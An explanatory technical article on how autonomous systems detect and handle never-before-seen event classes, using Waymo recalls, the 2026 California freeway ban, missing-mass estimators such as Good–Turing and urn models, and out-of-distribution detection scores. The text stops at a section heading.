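# How autonomous systems should handle kinds of events they have never seen: detection, safe defaults, human review and new categories

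## What counts as a novel event class, and what has to be done about it

An autonomous decision system sorts each observation into a class and acts on that class without waiting for a person. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and payment-fraud filters all work roughly this way. Engineers give the system a list of classes, examples of each, and a rule for what to do when one comes up. A class with both examples and a rule is a *known class*. Sooner or later the system encounters a kind of event that belongs to no known class. This is a *novel event class*, and the system has no examples of it and no specific expectation about how often it occurs.

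Whether an event is novel in this sense depends on the system. An event can be routine for police and most drivers but novel for a particular piece of software. Novelty also depends on how finely the engineers divided their list of event classes. A horse is a new kind of event for a system with only "dog" and "cat" on its list, but perhaps just an odd example for one that has "large animal".

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2017) separated "known unknowns", the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", which its models leave out. A diagnosis program that cannot tell which of two listed diseases a patient has faces a known unknown. If the patient has a disease missing from the program's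 list, that disease is an unknown unknown, and the program cannot represent it.

Dietterich gives two reasons why every AI system will have to act on an incomplete model. First, nobody can list all the conditions on which an action depends, or all its consequences. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs a tailpipe with no potato in it. Second, according to learning theory, a learned model's error rate is roughly proportional to its complexity divided by the amount of training data. A model of everything would be enormously complex, so it would need an enormous amount of data to be accurate.

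The boundary between the two kinds of unknown can move, though. Most classifiers reserve no probability for "none of the classes on the list". A system that does still cannot describe the missing class, but its designers can estimate how often one will turn up and decide in advance what the system should do then.

### Why a classifier picks a known class anyway

A hypothetical fleet of delivery robots works on a city's sidewalks. One morning a farmer herds sheep down a street on one of the routes. The robots' list includes dogs, strollers and parked bicycles, but not sheep.

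A typical classifier computes a raw score for each known class and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual conversion is the softmax formula:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here z(k) is the raw score for class k, and K is the number of known classes. In a simplified example with three classes, if the sheep score 5 for dog, 1 for stroller and 0 for parked bicycle, the exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the dog class gets 148.4 out of 152.1, or 97.6%. The formula has no term for "none of these", so all the probability goes to wrong classes. The robot then applies its rule for dogs, which is to edge past, and drives into the flock.

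The 97.6% should not be reassuring, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. It measures how much better one known class fits than the others, not whether any of them fits well. If every score were 10 lower, as might happen if the sheep matched all three classes far worse than a real dog matches the dog class, the output would still be 97.6%.

Strange inputs can even raise a classifier's confidence. In a simple two-class classifier with linear scores, the gap between the scores grows in proportion to the input's distance from the boundary between the classes. A gap of 4 gives a confidence of 98.2%. An input twice as far from the boundary has a gap of 8 and a confidence of 99.97%, even if the system has no examples in that region.

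Ordinary testing will not reveal this. Engineers can check whether the classifier is right about 97% of the time when its confidence is 97%, but even if it passes, the check covers only the kinds of event in the test set. Confidence often drops on unfamiliar inputs, so it is of some use in detecting them, but high confidence does not rule out a new kind of event.

The same gap is easier to see in Bayesian terms. A *prior* is the probability that a system gives to a class before it looks at the event, and a *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

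P(class | observation) = P(observation | class) × P(class) / P(observation)

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over every class on the list. Suppose dog and stroller are the only two classes, each with a prior of one half, and the camera records an image that would turn up once in a million dogs and once in a hundred million strollers. The posterior for dog is 99%, even though the image fits both classes very badly. The poor fit shows up in the denominator, which is about one in two million, but dividing by it removes that information from the posterior. Sheep have a prior of zero because nobody listed them, and since zero times anything is zero, no amount of evidence will raise their probability unless someone or something changes the list.

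Events are *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally probable. Under that assumption, the next event is drawn from the same mix as the earlier ones, so the rate of past surprises helps estimate the rate of future ones. The assumption fails when the world changes. If the city licenses rental scooters on June 1, even a long log from May is a poor guide to June.

### Five things that look alike

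An event can cause trouble without being novel. At least four other problems can look much like a novel event from the outside, and they need different fixes.

| Problem | Example from the robot fleet | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Novel class | Sheep on the sidewalk, with no class or rule for livestock | A new class with its own rule |
| Rare example of a known class | A dog with a wheeled harness for its back legs | More varied examples of dogs |
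| Known class under changed conditions | An ordinary dog in the first snow of the year | Examples from the new conditions |
| Sensor fault | Mud on the lens, which puts a dark shape in every image | Cleaning, or a hardware check |
| Familiar event handled badly | The robot correctly classifies a dog on a leash, then drives between dog and owner | A better rule for dogs on leashes |

A novel class is hardest to distinguish from a rare example of a known class, because both differ from most of what the classifier was trained on. A practical test is whether the rule for the nearest known class would produce the right response. The dog in the harness needs the same wide berth as any other dog, so it doesn't need a separate class, but sheep do because they require a different response.

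People most often mistake the case in the last row for novelty. The system recognized the event but responded wrongly, so a method that detects unfamiliar events will not catch the failure. Dietterich likewise treats errors in a system's model as a separate problem from aspects of the world that the model leaves out.

Recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provide real examples. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes cars that braked for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. Since the cars stopped for the bus, they had some rule for buses, and the fault lay in that rule or its execution.

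Another recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. This looks like a known class of event under changed conditions. Flooded roads are harder to classify. A recall letter from NHTSA (2026) describes software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the software detected something, but it doesn't show what class, if any, the software assigned to the water.

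### The Waymo freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes two incidents that led to the order. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. These are probably different problems, although both can look like a machine meeting the unexpected.

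A traffic break, or rolling roadblock, is a maneuver in which a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to clear the road ahead for a crew or an accident scene. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked that too. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, attributes the behavior to software that cannot always interpret novel situations. This is a journalist's interpretation of a video, but it is plausible. Software with no class for a rolling roadblock might have classified the patrol car as slow traffic and applied the usual rule, which is to overtake. The software may instead have had a suitable class but ranked it below some other consideration, and we cannot tell from the video which happened.

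By the end of June, freeway construction closures were already a known class for Waymo under the definition above, because it had both examples of them and a rule for them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo about an earlier recall, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on June 16 and started to resume freeway service on June 25. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight against other freeway hazards.

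The cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three came after another software update, which Waymo had released on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The DMV's stated reason for calling the cars an "imminent hazard" was this known class of event, the repeated entries into construction zones, rather than the roadblock in the striking video. The DMV also noted that the Burlingame incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026).

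The public record does not show how the cars classified what they saw in any of these incidents. In its summer filing, Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. In the first case, a car may have classified the cones correctly and still steered between them to avoid something else. The second is a recognition problem, perhaps caused by an unusual layout or poor light. For the autumn incidents, Wilkins quotes a phrase about "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that recognition was at least part of the problem. Without logs of the software's output, outsiders cannot tell how much each fault contributed, so the ban does not prove that robotaxis cannot cope with novelty.

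Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It took its cars off freeways in its other markets as well, and on November 19 it filed two recalls. Rivers notes that each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The company had no permanent fix for the closed lanes at that point.

### The steps, and the two errors to trade off

If the roadblock had been new to the car, a good procedure would have let the car respond without identifying it. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before encountering one and was confused, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A system can do something similar if its designers have arranged for the following steps.

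1. **Flag.** The system computes a *novelty score*, a number meant to be higher when an event fits no known class, and marks the event if the score passes a threshold.
2. **Default.** Until someone has decided what the event is, the system takes a *conservative default*, such as stopping or slowing down.
3. **Review.** A person, the *reviewer*, receives the case and decides what the event is or what to do about it.
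4. **Registration.** If no known class fits, the operator adds a new one to the list. At first it is a *provisional class* with restricted effects, and it starts from an *uninformative prior*, a probability distribution chosen to assume as little as possible.
5. **Later correction.** As more cases come in, the operator confirms the provisional class, merges it with another or deletes it.

The operator first needs to estimate how often new classes will appear, because that determines how many reviewers to hire and how much the system for handling those classes is worth.

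Waymo's summer remedy already includes parts of this sequence. The updated software reduces speed when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, which is a default for an uncertain case, and Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that enter one. Pulling the whole fleet off the freeways is a much broader default that requires no detection but eliminates every freeway trip.

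The record is weakest on correction. Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo tried quick fixes for flooded roads, school buses and construction zones, and that further incidents followed each one. Federal investigators are now asking whether the school-bus update failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations in that inquiry happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. A new class or rule is a guess about what will work, so somebody has to keep checking it against later events.

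The flag can be wrong in two ways. A *false flag* marks an event that belongs to a known class, so the system stops unnecessarily and wastes a reviewer's time. When the system misses a novel event, it forces the event into a known class and acts on the wrong rule. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces misses but produces more false flags. With a given novelty score, no threshold eliminates both errors, so the designers have to compare the consequences of each.

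The delivery fleet makes the comparison concrete. Its figures are invented and stay fixed from here on:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Events in the log | 10,000 |
| Known classes in the log | 40 |
| Classes seen exactly once | 12 |
| New events per day | 2,000 |
| Cost of stopping, needed or not | 4 units |
| Cost of ordinary handling when the robot misreads the event | 500 units |
| Time for one review | 15 minutes |

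The 4 units stand for a late delivery and a robot in people's way. The 500 units are an average over everything from a crushed parcel to an injured pedestrian, and a real operator would know that figure much less precisely than the first. Dietterich warns that optimization assumes its objective is correct, and that the solution the model rates best is often where the model is most likely to be wrong. Any threshold calculated from these two figures has the same weakness.

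At the current rate, 10,000 events is five days of work, so the log might include a weekend but cannot cover both summer and winter. This is weak support for assuming exchangeability. One misread event also causes as much loss as 125 stops. A fleet that stopped for every event would lose 8,000 units a day, as much as one that never stopped and misread 16 events a day. Sending all 2,000 daily events to reviewers would take 500 hours a day, or more than sixty people working eight-hour shifts.

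## Estimating how often new classes will appear

The delivery company cannot review everything, so it wants to know how many of its daily events will belong to a class it has never seen. The question looks unanswerable, because nobody can assign a probability to sheep before anyone has thought of sheep. Zabell points out in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that this differs from seeing something people had considered and judged impossible, because here they have no earlier belief to revise.

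A system can avoid this problem by predicting only whether the next event will be new, not what it will be. Suppose the log begins with a dog, a stroller, another dog and a bicycle. Without the names, the pattern is new, new, repeat of the first, new. Someone who had never heard of dogs or strollers could list that pattern in advance and give it a probability. Schipper (2022) calls this "delabeling" in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*. It requires only *awareness of unawareness*, or knowing that there are things one cannot yet conceive of.

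Statisticians call the probability that the next event belongs to an unseen class the *missing mass*. The best-known estimate of it uses only two counts from the log.

### Counting the classes seen once

The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of classes seen exactly once) / (number of events seen)

Alan Turing developed this estimator while working on the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for it, but Good later forgot the details.

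*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) derives this estimate by removing each event from the log in turn, checking whether its class would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999, and putting it back. The class would have been new only if it occurs exactly once in the full log. In the robot fleet's log, 12 of the 10,000 events meet this condition, so the estimated chance that the next event belongs to a new class is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At 2,000 events a day, that is 2.4 new events.

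Dividing the number of classes seen exactly once, or *singletons*, by the number of events n gives an estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of the classes not yet seen. A class with probability p is absent from n events with probability (1 − p)^n, so it adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n − 1), so it adds p(1 − p)^(n − 1) to the expected value of the estimate. The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare class, and both are close to zero for a common class.

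The 2.4 counts events, and two of them might belong to the same new class. For the number of new classes there is a related formula, Good–Toulmin, which Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, set out alongside Good–Turing. If the next batch of events is t times as large as the log, the expected number of new classes is

t × (classes seen once) − t² × (classes seen twice) + t³ × (classes seen three times) − …

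One day is a fifth of the fleet's log, so t is 0.2. The first term is 2.4, and each class seen twice reduces the estimate by 0.04. The formula works well up to t = 1 and can become unstable beyond that, so a five-day log supports a forecast of about five more days.

A forecast based on only 12 singletons is imprecise. If the count of singletons varies as counts of rare events usually do, an observed 12 is compatible with a long-run average of about 6 to 21, or 1.2 to 4.2 new events a day. Feldman and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee that holds for every possible mix of classes. It caps the mean squared error at 3.5/n, which allows a typical error of 1.9 percentage points at n = 10,000, about sixteen times the estimate itself. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that the ratio of the estimate to the true value need not approach 1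 as the log grows without assumptions about the mix.

Vipulanandan and colleagues give an example of how fragile the estimate can be. A language model answers the same question fifteen times, and its answers have six different meanings, three of which occur only once. Good–Turing therefore gives a 20% chance of a new meaning. This is close to the example's true value of 21%, but if one more or one fewer meaning had occurred only once, the estimate would have changed by almost seven percentage points. Their correction pulls unreliable estimates toward 50%. It would raise the fleet's estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. In their synthetic experiments, it estimated missing mass about as well as plain Good–Turing.

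A more practical weakness is that the formula needs correct labels. If the robot files a sheep under "dog", the log loses a singleton and the estimate comes out too low. Splitting dogs by breed makes it too high, because each breed seen only once adds a singleton. One alternative is to measure the share of events that have no close neighbor in the log. Feldman and colleagues show that this share estimates the probability that the next event will resemble nothing seen so far, with an error that shrinks at the same rate as for ordinary missing mass. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, proves a similar result for events that resemble something seen a given number of times. Engineers still have to decide what counts as close, and the proofs assume that they decide before looking at the log.

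### Urns with a ball for the unknown

If a log has no singletons, Good–Turing gives a missing mass of exactly zero, which is implausible. An older approach avoids this by reserving some probability for new classes. In 1838, Augustus De Morgan proposed adding one extra category to the known ones, for kinds not yet observed. If no classes were known beforehand, the probability that the next event falls in this category after T events is 1/(T + 1).

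Zabell explains the rule with an urn that starts with a single black ball. Someone draws a ball at random. If it is colored, they return it with another ball of the same color. If it is black, they return it with a ball of a new color. Each color stands for a class, and drawing the black ball means meeting a new class. After T draws, the urn holds T + 1 balls, one of them black, so the fleet's probability of meeting a new class next is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%.

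The population geneticist Warren Ewens arrived at a more general model, in which the black ball has a weight θ (theta) that need not be 1. The probability of a new class becomes θ/(T + θ). The second event has a 50% chance of belonging to a different class from the first when θ is 1, as in De Morgan's model, and an 83% chance when θ is 5.

Schipper gives the expected number of classes after T events as the sum of θ/(θ + i − 1) for i from 1 to T. Setting this sum to 40 for the fleet's 10,000 events gives a θ of about 5.2 and a probability of about 0.05% that the next event belongs to a new class. Dirichlet process clustering, a common machine-learning method, opens new clusters by the same rule.

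In both models, the chance of a new class depends only on how many events have gone by. A fleet that has met 200 classes gets the same forecast as one that has met 5, provided that θ is the same. The two-parameter rule of Pitman and Zabell drops this restriction:

P(new) = (a × classes seen + θ) / (T + θ)

Here a is at least 0 and less than 1. In the urn, each draw of the black ball adds a to the black weight and adds a new color of weight 1 − a. Each discovery therefore makes further discoveries a little more likely. A known class that has appeared m times has probability (m − a)/(T + θ), so all the probabilities add up to one. With a = 0.3 and θ = 1, the fleet's figure is 13/10,001, or 0.13%.

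| Rule | Calculation | P(next event is new) | New events per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan | 1 / 10,001 | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| Ewens, θ = 5.2 | 5.2 / 10,005.2 | 0.05% | 1.0 |
| Good–Turing | 12 / 10,000 | 0.12% | 2.4 |
| Two-parameter, a = 0.3, θ = 1 | 13 / 10,001 | 0.13% | 2.6 |

### Choosing among the estimates

The highest estimate is thirteen times the lowest, but the difference in review time hardly matters. At 15 minutes per event, reviewing new events would take 3 minutes a day at the lowest estimate and 39 minutes at the highest.

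The choice of estimate matters much more for how many false flags the company should accept. Catching a new event saves 496 units, because a misreading costs 500 and a stop costs 4. A detector that caught every new event would save about 100 units a day on De Morgan's figure, enough to pay for 25 needless stops, and about 1,190 on the Good–Turing figure, enough for almost 300. If it also raised 100 false flags a day, those would cost 400 units, so the detector would lose money on De Morgan's figure but be well worth having on the Good–Turing figure.

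The log gives reasons to prefer the higher figures. De Morgan's rule, with θ = 1, predicts about 10 classes in 10,000 events, but the log has 40. The Ewens model matches the 40 because θ was chosen to fit it, but the model also predicts about θ singletons, which here is about 5. The log has 12, so the fleet's events have a longer tail of rare classes than the model predicts.

The two-parameter rule does better. In a long log, the share of classes seen exactly once should approach *a*, and here that share is 12 of 40, or 0.3. This is also why the rule's answer is so close to Good–Turing's, since *a* times the number of classes is 0.3 × 40 = 12, the number of classes seen once. The rule predicts about 55 classes rather than 40, but the difference is unremarkable given a standard deviation of about 24.

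The models diverge further over time. After 100,000 events, or fifty days, the Ewens model predicts one new class every ten days, while the two-parameter rule predicts one every two days. That difference would matter to a company deciding whether to keep paying for novelty detection next quarter.

For now, 0.12% is a reasonable working figure. The company can easily test it by computing the estimate from the first three days of the log and counting how many events in the last two days were new. If the estimate differs greatly from the count, the company should rely on the count.

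### What happens to old beliefs

Probabilities must add up to one, so when the system assigns some probability to a new class, such as livestock, it must lower others. The rate at which new classes appear does not determine which probabilities to lower or by how much.

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested reserving some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis*, which says that none of the stated hypotheses is true. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the probabilities of the old ones stay the same. For the fleet, the missing mass could serve as this reserve. A zero prior for sheep would then no longer rule them out permanently, because a new livestock class could take its probability from the 0.12%.

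Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the observation under each hypothesis. An engineer can estimate how often a dog produces a given camera image, but nobody can estimate how often the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", does. The catch-all can have a prior, but the image can't be used to update it in the usual way. In what they call open-minded Bayesianism, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn leave the catch-all's probabilities unspecified until someone states a new hypothesis, and then work out how well that hypothesis explains the evidence already collected.

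Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, instead reduce the probability of every old possibility by the same proportion. Suppose a robot's classes are dog at 60%, stroller at 30% and bicycle at 10%, and its operator assigns 10% to livestock, a new class. The old figures shrink to 54%, 27% and 9%, and a dog is still twice as likely as a stroller. The theory is called reverse Bayesianism because it reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which eliminates possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out something people had thought possible.

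The rule is sensible for dogs and strollers, but in some cases the ratio should change. Suppose a robot stops at the same corner every Tuesday, and its engineers think a faulty sensor is somewhat more likely than heavy foot traffic. Then a colleague wonders whether there is a weekly market nearby, which none of them had considered. Nobody has confirmed the market, but foot traffic now looks more likely relative to a faulty sensor than it did before, because a market would bring crowds on exactly one day a week.

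Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object to reverse Bayesianism, arguing that a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Anna Mahtani goes further, arguing that no plausible restriction of the principle gives the right results. Mahtani thinks the right result depends on attitudes people already have toward propositions they are unaware of.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, offers a weaker rule called extended Bayesianism. A patient gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. The doctor then explains that C has two variants, and that tests rule out the second. The patient first divides C's probability between the variants, say 1/8 each, and then eliminates the second by ordinary Bayesian updating. This leaves A at 4/7, B at 2/7 and the first variant of C at 1/7. A remains twice as likely as B because the news was only about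 C, whose probability has fallen from 1/4 to 1/7. The rule doesn't specify how to divide C's probability, so two reasonable patients could end up with different figures.

If new evidence could be either true or false within each old possibility, Piermont's rule allows almost any change to the old probabilities. The engineers are in this situation if they learn that the market exists. If they have only thought of the market, the rule requires them to keep the old probabilities unchanged, so Steele and Stefánsson's objection still applies.

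Schipper connects this debate to the urns by showing that De Morgan's rule, the Ewens model and the two-parameter rule all satisfy reverse Bayesianism. Suppose the log contains 3,000 dogs and 1,000 strollers. Under the two-parameter rule, the ratio of their probabilities is (3,000 − a) to (1,000 − a), and it stays the same when the first sheep appears. Schipper also shows that exchangeability alone does not guarantee reverse Bayesianism. The guarantee comes from the further assumption that the probability of a known class depends only on how often it has appeared and on the total number of events.

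The market was a reason to rethink the explanations already on the list, and an urn model cannot represent such a reason. So a system can reasonably scale down its existing class frequencies automatically when it gains a class, but a person should reassess the probabilities if they concern explanations of what went wrong.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that revises its beliefs about cause and effect when it sees something that none of its current models can explain. Even after repeated revision, the agent may never reach correct beliefs, because its own actions can keep producing evidence that fits the wrong ones. In the paper's example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before every dawn and takes each sunrise as proof that the ritual works. A fleet that stops for every flock has a similar problem, because it collects no evidence about whether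 passing slowly would have been safe.

### Where the estimates fail

All the estimates above assume exchangeability, but they can still be good enough when the world is changing somewhat. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) describes work by the engineer Alon Orlitsky, who, with his students, used Good–Turing to predict terrorist incidents in cities that had seen few or none the year before. The data covered more than 50,000 events in some 12,000 cities from 1992 to 2010, and Orlitsky said the predictions closely matched what happened. Other workshop participants warned that the method ignores structure in the data, such as where the cities are, and that people must keep recalculating the estimates because systems evolve.

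Drift could easily cause the fleet to meet far more new events than estimated. If the newly licensed rental scooters make up 1% of sidewalk events, the robots will meet 20 of them on the first day, compared with a forecast of 2.4 new events of all kinds. A call to the city's licensing office might have given some warning. The company can at least notice drift quickly by counting first-time classes every day. If new events arrived independently at the forecast rate, seven or more would occur on only about 1% of days.

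Adversaries are a worse problem, because they choose what happens next. Orlitsky acknowledged that these approaches do not work in some situations involving competition. In a payment-fraud filter's log, for example, the singletons reflect the schemes criminals have tried so far. A criminal who finds a gap in the list of classes will use it as often as possible, so the new class may go from nothing to hundreds of cases overnight. An attacker can also push the estimate up by sending harmless but unusual events. Adding 88 one-off events to the fleet's log would raise the estimate from 0.12% to about 1%, and the company might respond by hiring reviewers it does not need or by loosening its threshold for a flag.

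Clustered arrivals can distort the Good–Turing estimate even when the environment is stable and nobody has manipulated the log. A flock of thirty sheep can enter the log as thirty events, so livestock is not counted as a class seen only once and adds nothing to the estimate. In an extreme case, if two robots had recorded each of the fleet's twelve rare events, the log would contain no classes seen only once. The estimate would then be zero, even though new classes were just as likely to appear as before. Counting encounters instead of individual detections removes much of this error if engineers can tell where one encounter ends and the next begins.

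The reviewers' workload can vary widely from day to day. An average of 2.4 new events a day could mean none for thirteen days and then 34 sheep on the fourteenth. If the robots sent each sheep as a separate case, one reviewer would need eight and a half hours to review them.

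## Scores that show an event fits no known class

The fleet is forecast to encounter about 2.4 new events a day, but the forecast can't identify which of the day's 2,000 events they will be. To find them, each robot needs a novelty score that it can compute from a single observation. Most such scores come from two overlapping fields. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* judges whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Open-set recognition* lets a classifier label an input as belonging to none of its known classes.

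Researchers in both fields usually test a score on a mixture of known and novel examples and report two figures. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a random novel example gets a higher novelty score than a random known one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect score gives 100%. The other figure is the share of novel examples accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known examples. Papers call this the false positive rate because they count "accepted as known" as the positive result. For the fleet it is a miss rate, and the same threshold produces about 100 false flags a day.

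### Confidence and energy

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed flagging an input if its highest softmax probability is low. This method needs no extra training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it remains competitive with much more elaborate methods. The score fails when the classifier is confident but wrong, as when the robot takes the sheep for a dog with 97.6% confidence.

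The energy score, which dates from 2020, uses the raw class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities:

E(x) = −T × log[exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

T is a constant that engineers often set to 1, and a higher energy means a more novel input. The sheep's raw scores were 5, 1 and 0, which give an energy of about −5. If every score were 10 lower, softmax would still give 97.6%, but the energy would be about +5. Energy therefore rises when an input fits every class poorly, but it doesn't help if the sheep gets a high raw score for "dog".

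Both scores also flag some known events as new. Many pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes. A classifier is reasonably unsure which label to pick for these, even though nothing in the picture is new. When Li and colleagues compared such pictures with pictures of novel classes, the AUC was only about 60%. On images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, the scores did about as well as chance. Confidence, energy and two similar scores missed more than 60% of novel images on average across 14 models.

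### Distance from known examples

Before a neural network scores the classes, it converts an image into a list of numbers, its *features*. A distance score measures how far these features lie from those of the training examples. The best-known version is the Mahalanobis distance:

M(x) = the smallest value, over all classes k, of (h − μ(k))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(k))

Here h is the input's feature list, μ(k) is the average feature list for class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula squares the difference between the input and the class average on each feature, divides it by that feature's variance and adds the results. Suppose a sheep differs from the average dog by 2 units on each of two features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The first difference adds 1 to the total and the second adds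 16, because dogs differ little from one another on the second feature.

The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single oval cloud of points. Nearest-neighbor scores avoid this assumption by measuring the distance from an event to, say, its tenth-closest training example. However, engineers have to store the training examples, and a rare member of a known class, such as the dog with a wheeled harness, may still be far from all of them.

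The more serious problem is that nothing in training pushes a network to learn features that don't help it separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The fleet's network may likewise ignore wool if wool doesn't help it distinguish dogs from strollers.

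### Density and reconstruction

Engineers can train a model of ordinary inputs instead of using a classifier. A density model assigns each input a probability density p(x), which should be low for unusual inputs. A reconstruction model compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and the size of the error is the novelty score. A model trained only on ordinary sidewalks should rebuild a sheep badly, which gives the sheep a high score. But the same model can easily rebuild a plain gray tarp lying across the sidewalk, so the tarp gets a low score even if no tarp appeared in the training images.

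Such scores are common in driving research. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a planner that runs several density models and requests feedback from an expert driver when it is uncertain. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) criticizes the field for testing too few kinds of detectors, sometimes only reconstruction-based ones.

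A worse model of ordinary inputs can make a better detector, as Li and colleagues show with a simple example. Known values follow a bell curve centered on 0, and novel values follow an equally wide curve centered on 2. A perfect model of the known values gives low density to extreme values on both sides, although most of the novel ones are on the right, and its AUC is about 86%. A model centered far to the left describes the known values poorly, but its AUC is about 92% because its density falls steadily toward the right.

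The same thing happened with real images. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features less accurate, it became better at detecting novel images. A detector needs the ratio of p(x | novel) to p(x), but training on known examples provides only p(x).

### Classifiers with a place for the unknown

OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced in 2016, adds an "unknown" class without needing examples of it. For each known class, it averages the raw scores of correctly classified training examples and fits a curve to the distances of the examples farthest from that average. It then gives a new input a weight w(k) between 0 and 1 for each class k. The weight is close to 1 if the input is farther from the class average than nearly all of those distant examples. In simplified form, OpenMax multiplies each raw score z(k) by 1 − w(k), adds the amounts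 removed to the unknown class's score, and applies softmax.

If w is 0.9 for "dog" and 0 for the other classes, the sheep's score for "dog" drops from 5 to 0.5 and the unknown class gets 4.5. After softmax, the unknown class has a probability of about 94%. But if the sheep's raw scores resemble a typical dog's, w is near zero and the system still labels the sheep a dog.

Engineers can also train the extra class on examples of things outside the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes. This approach works if the designers can guess roughly what new events will look like, but they often can't.

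A related method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. In the same paper, it improved detection on most tests of new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. A fleet that used it might flag more sheep as unknown but recognize fewer dogs in the snow.

### Matching images to class names

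CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pairs of images and captions. It can compare a photograph with the text "a photo of a dog" without being given examples of dogs for the task. To get a novelty score, engineers give it the names of the known classes, apply softmax to the similarities between the image and each name, and take the highest value. Like the confidence score computed from trained classes, this score measures only how well the image fits one class relative to the others.

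*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this score with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and scenes, textures and wildlife from other collections as novel. The AUC was 90.2% and the miss rate was 37.6%. On bird photographs, with some species known and others novel, the AUC fell to 75.4% and the miss rate rose to 73%.

Some newer methods also give CLIP many names that are not on the list of known classes. If an added name, such as "sheep", fits better than any known class, the robot flags the event. One of these methods reduced the miss rate on the ImageNet test to 22.3%. This may be the most practical option for the fleet, since a large dictionary contains far more things than the robots have rules for. But CLIP's training data probably included most of the test's "novel" classes, so the results are weaker evidence about things that are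 missing from that data, such as a kind of vehicle that came out last month.

### When a general and a specific model disagree

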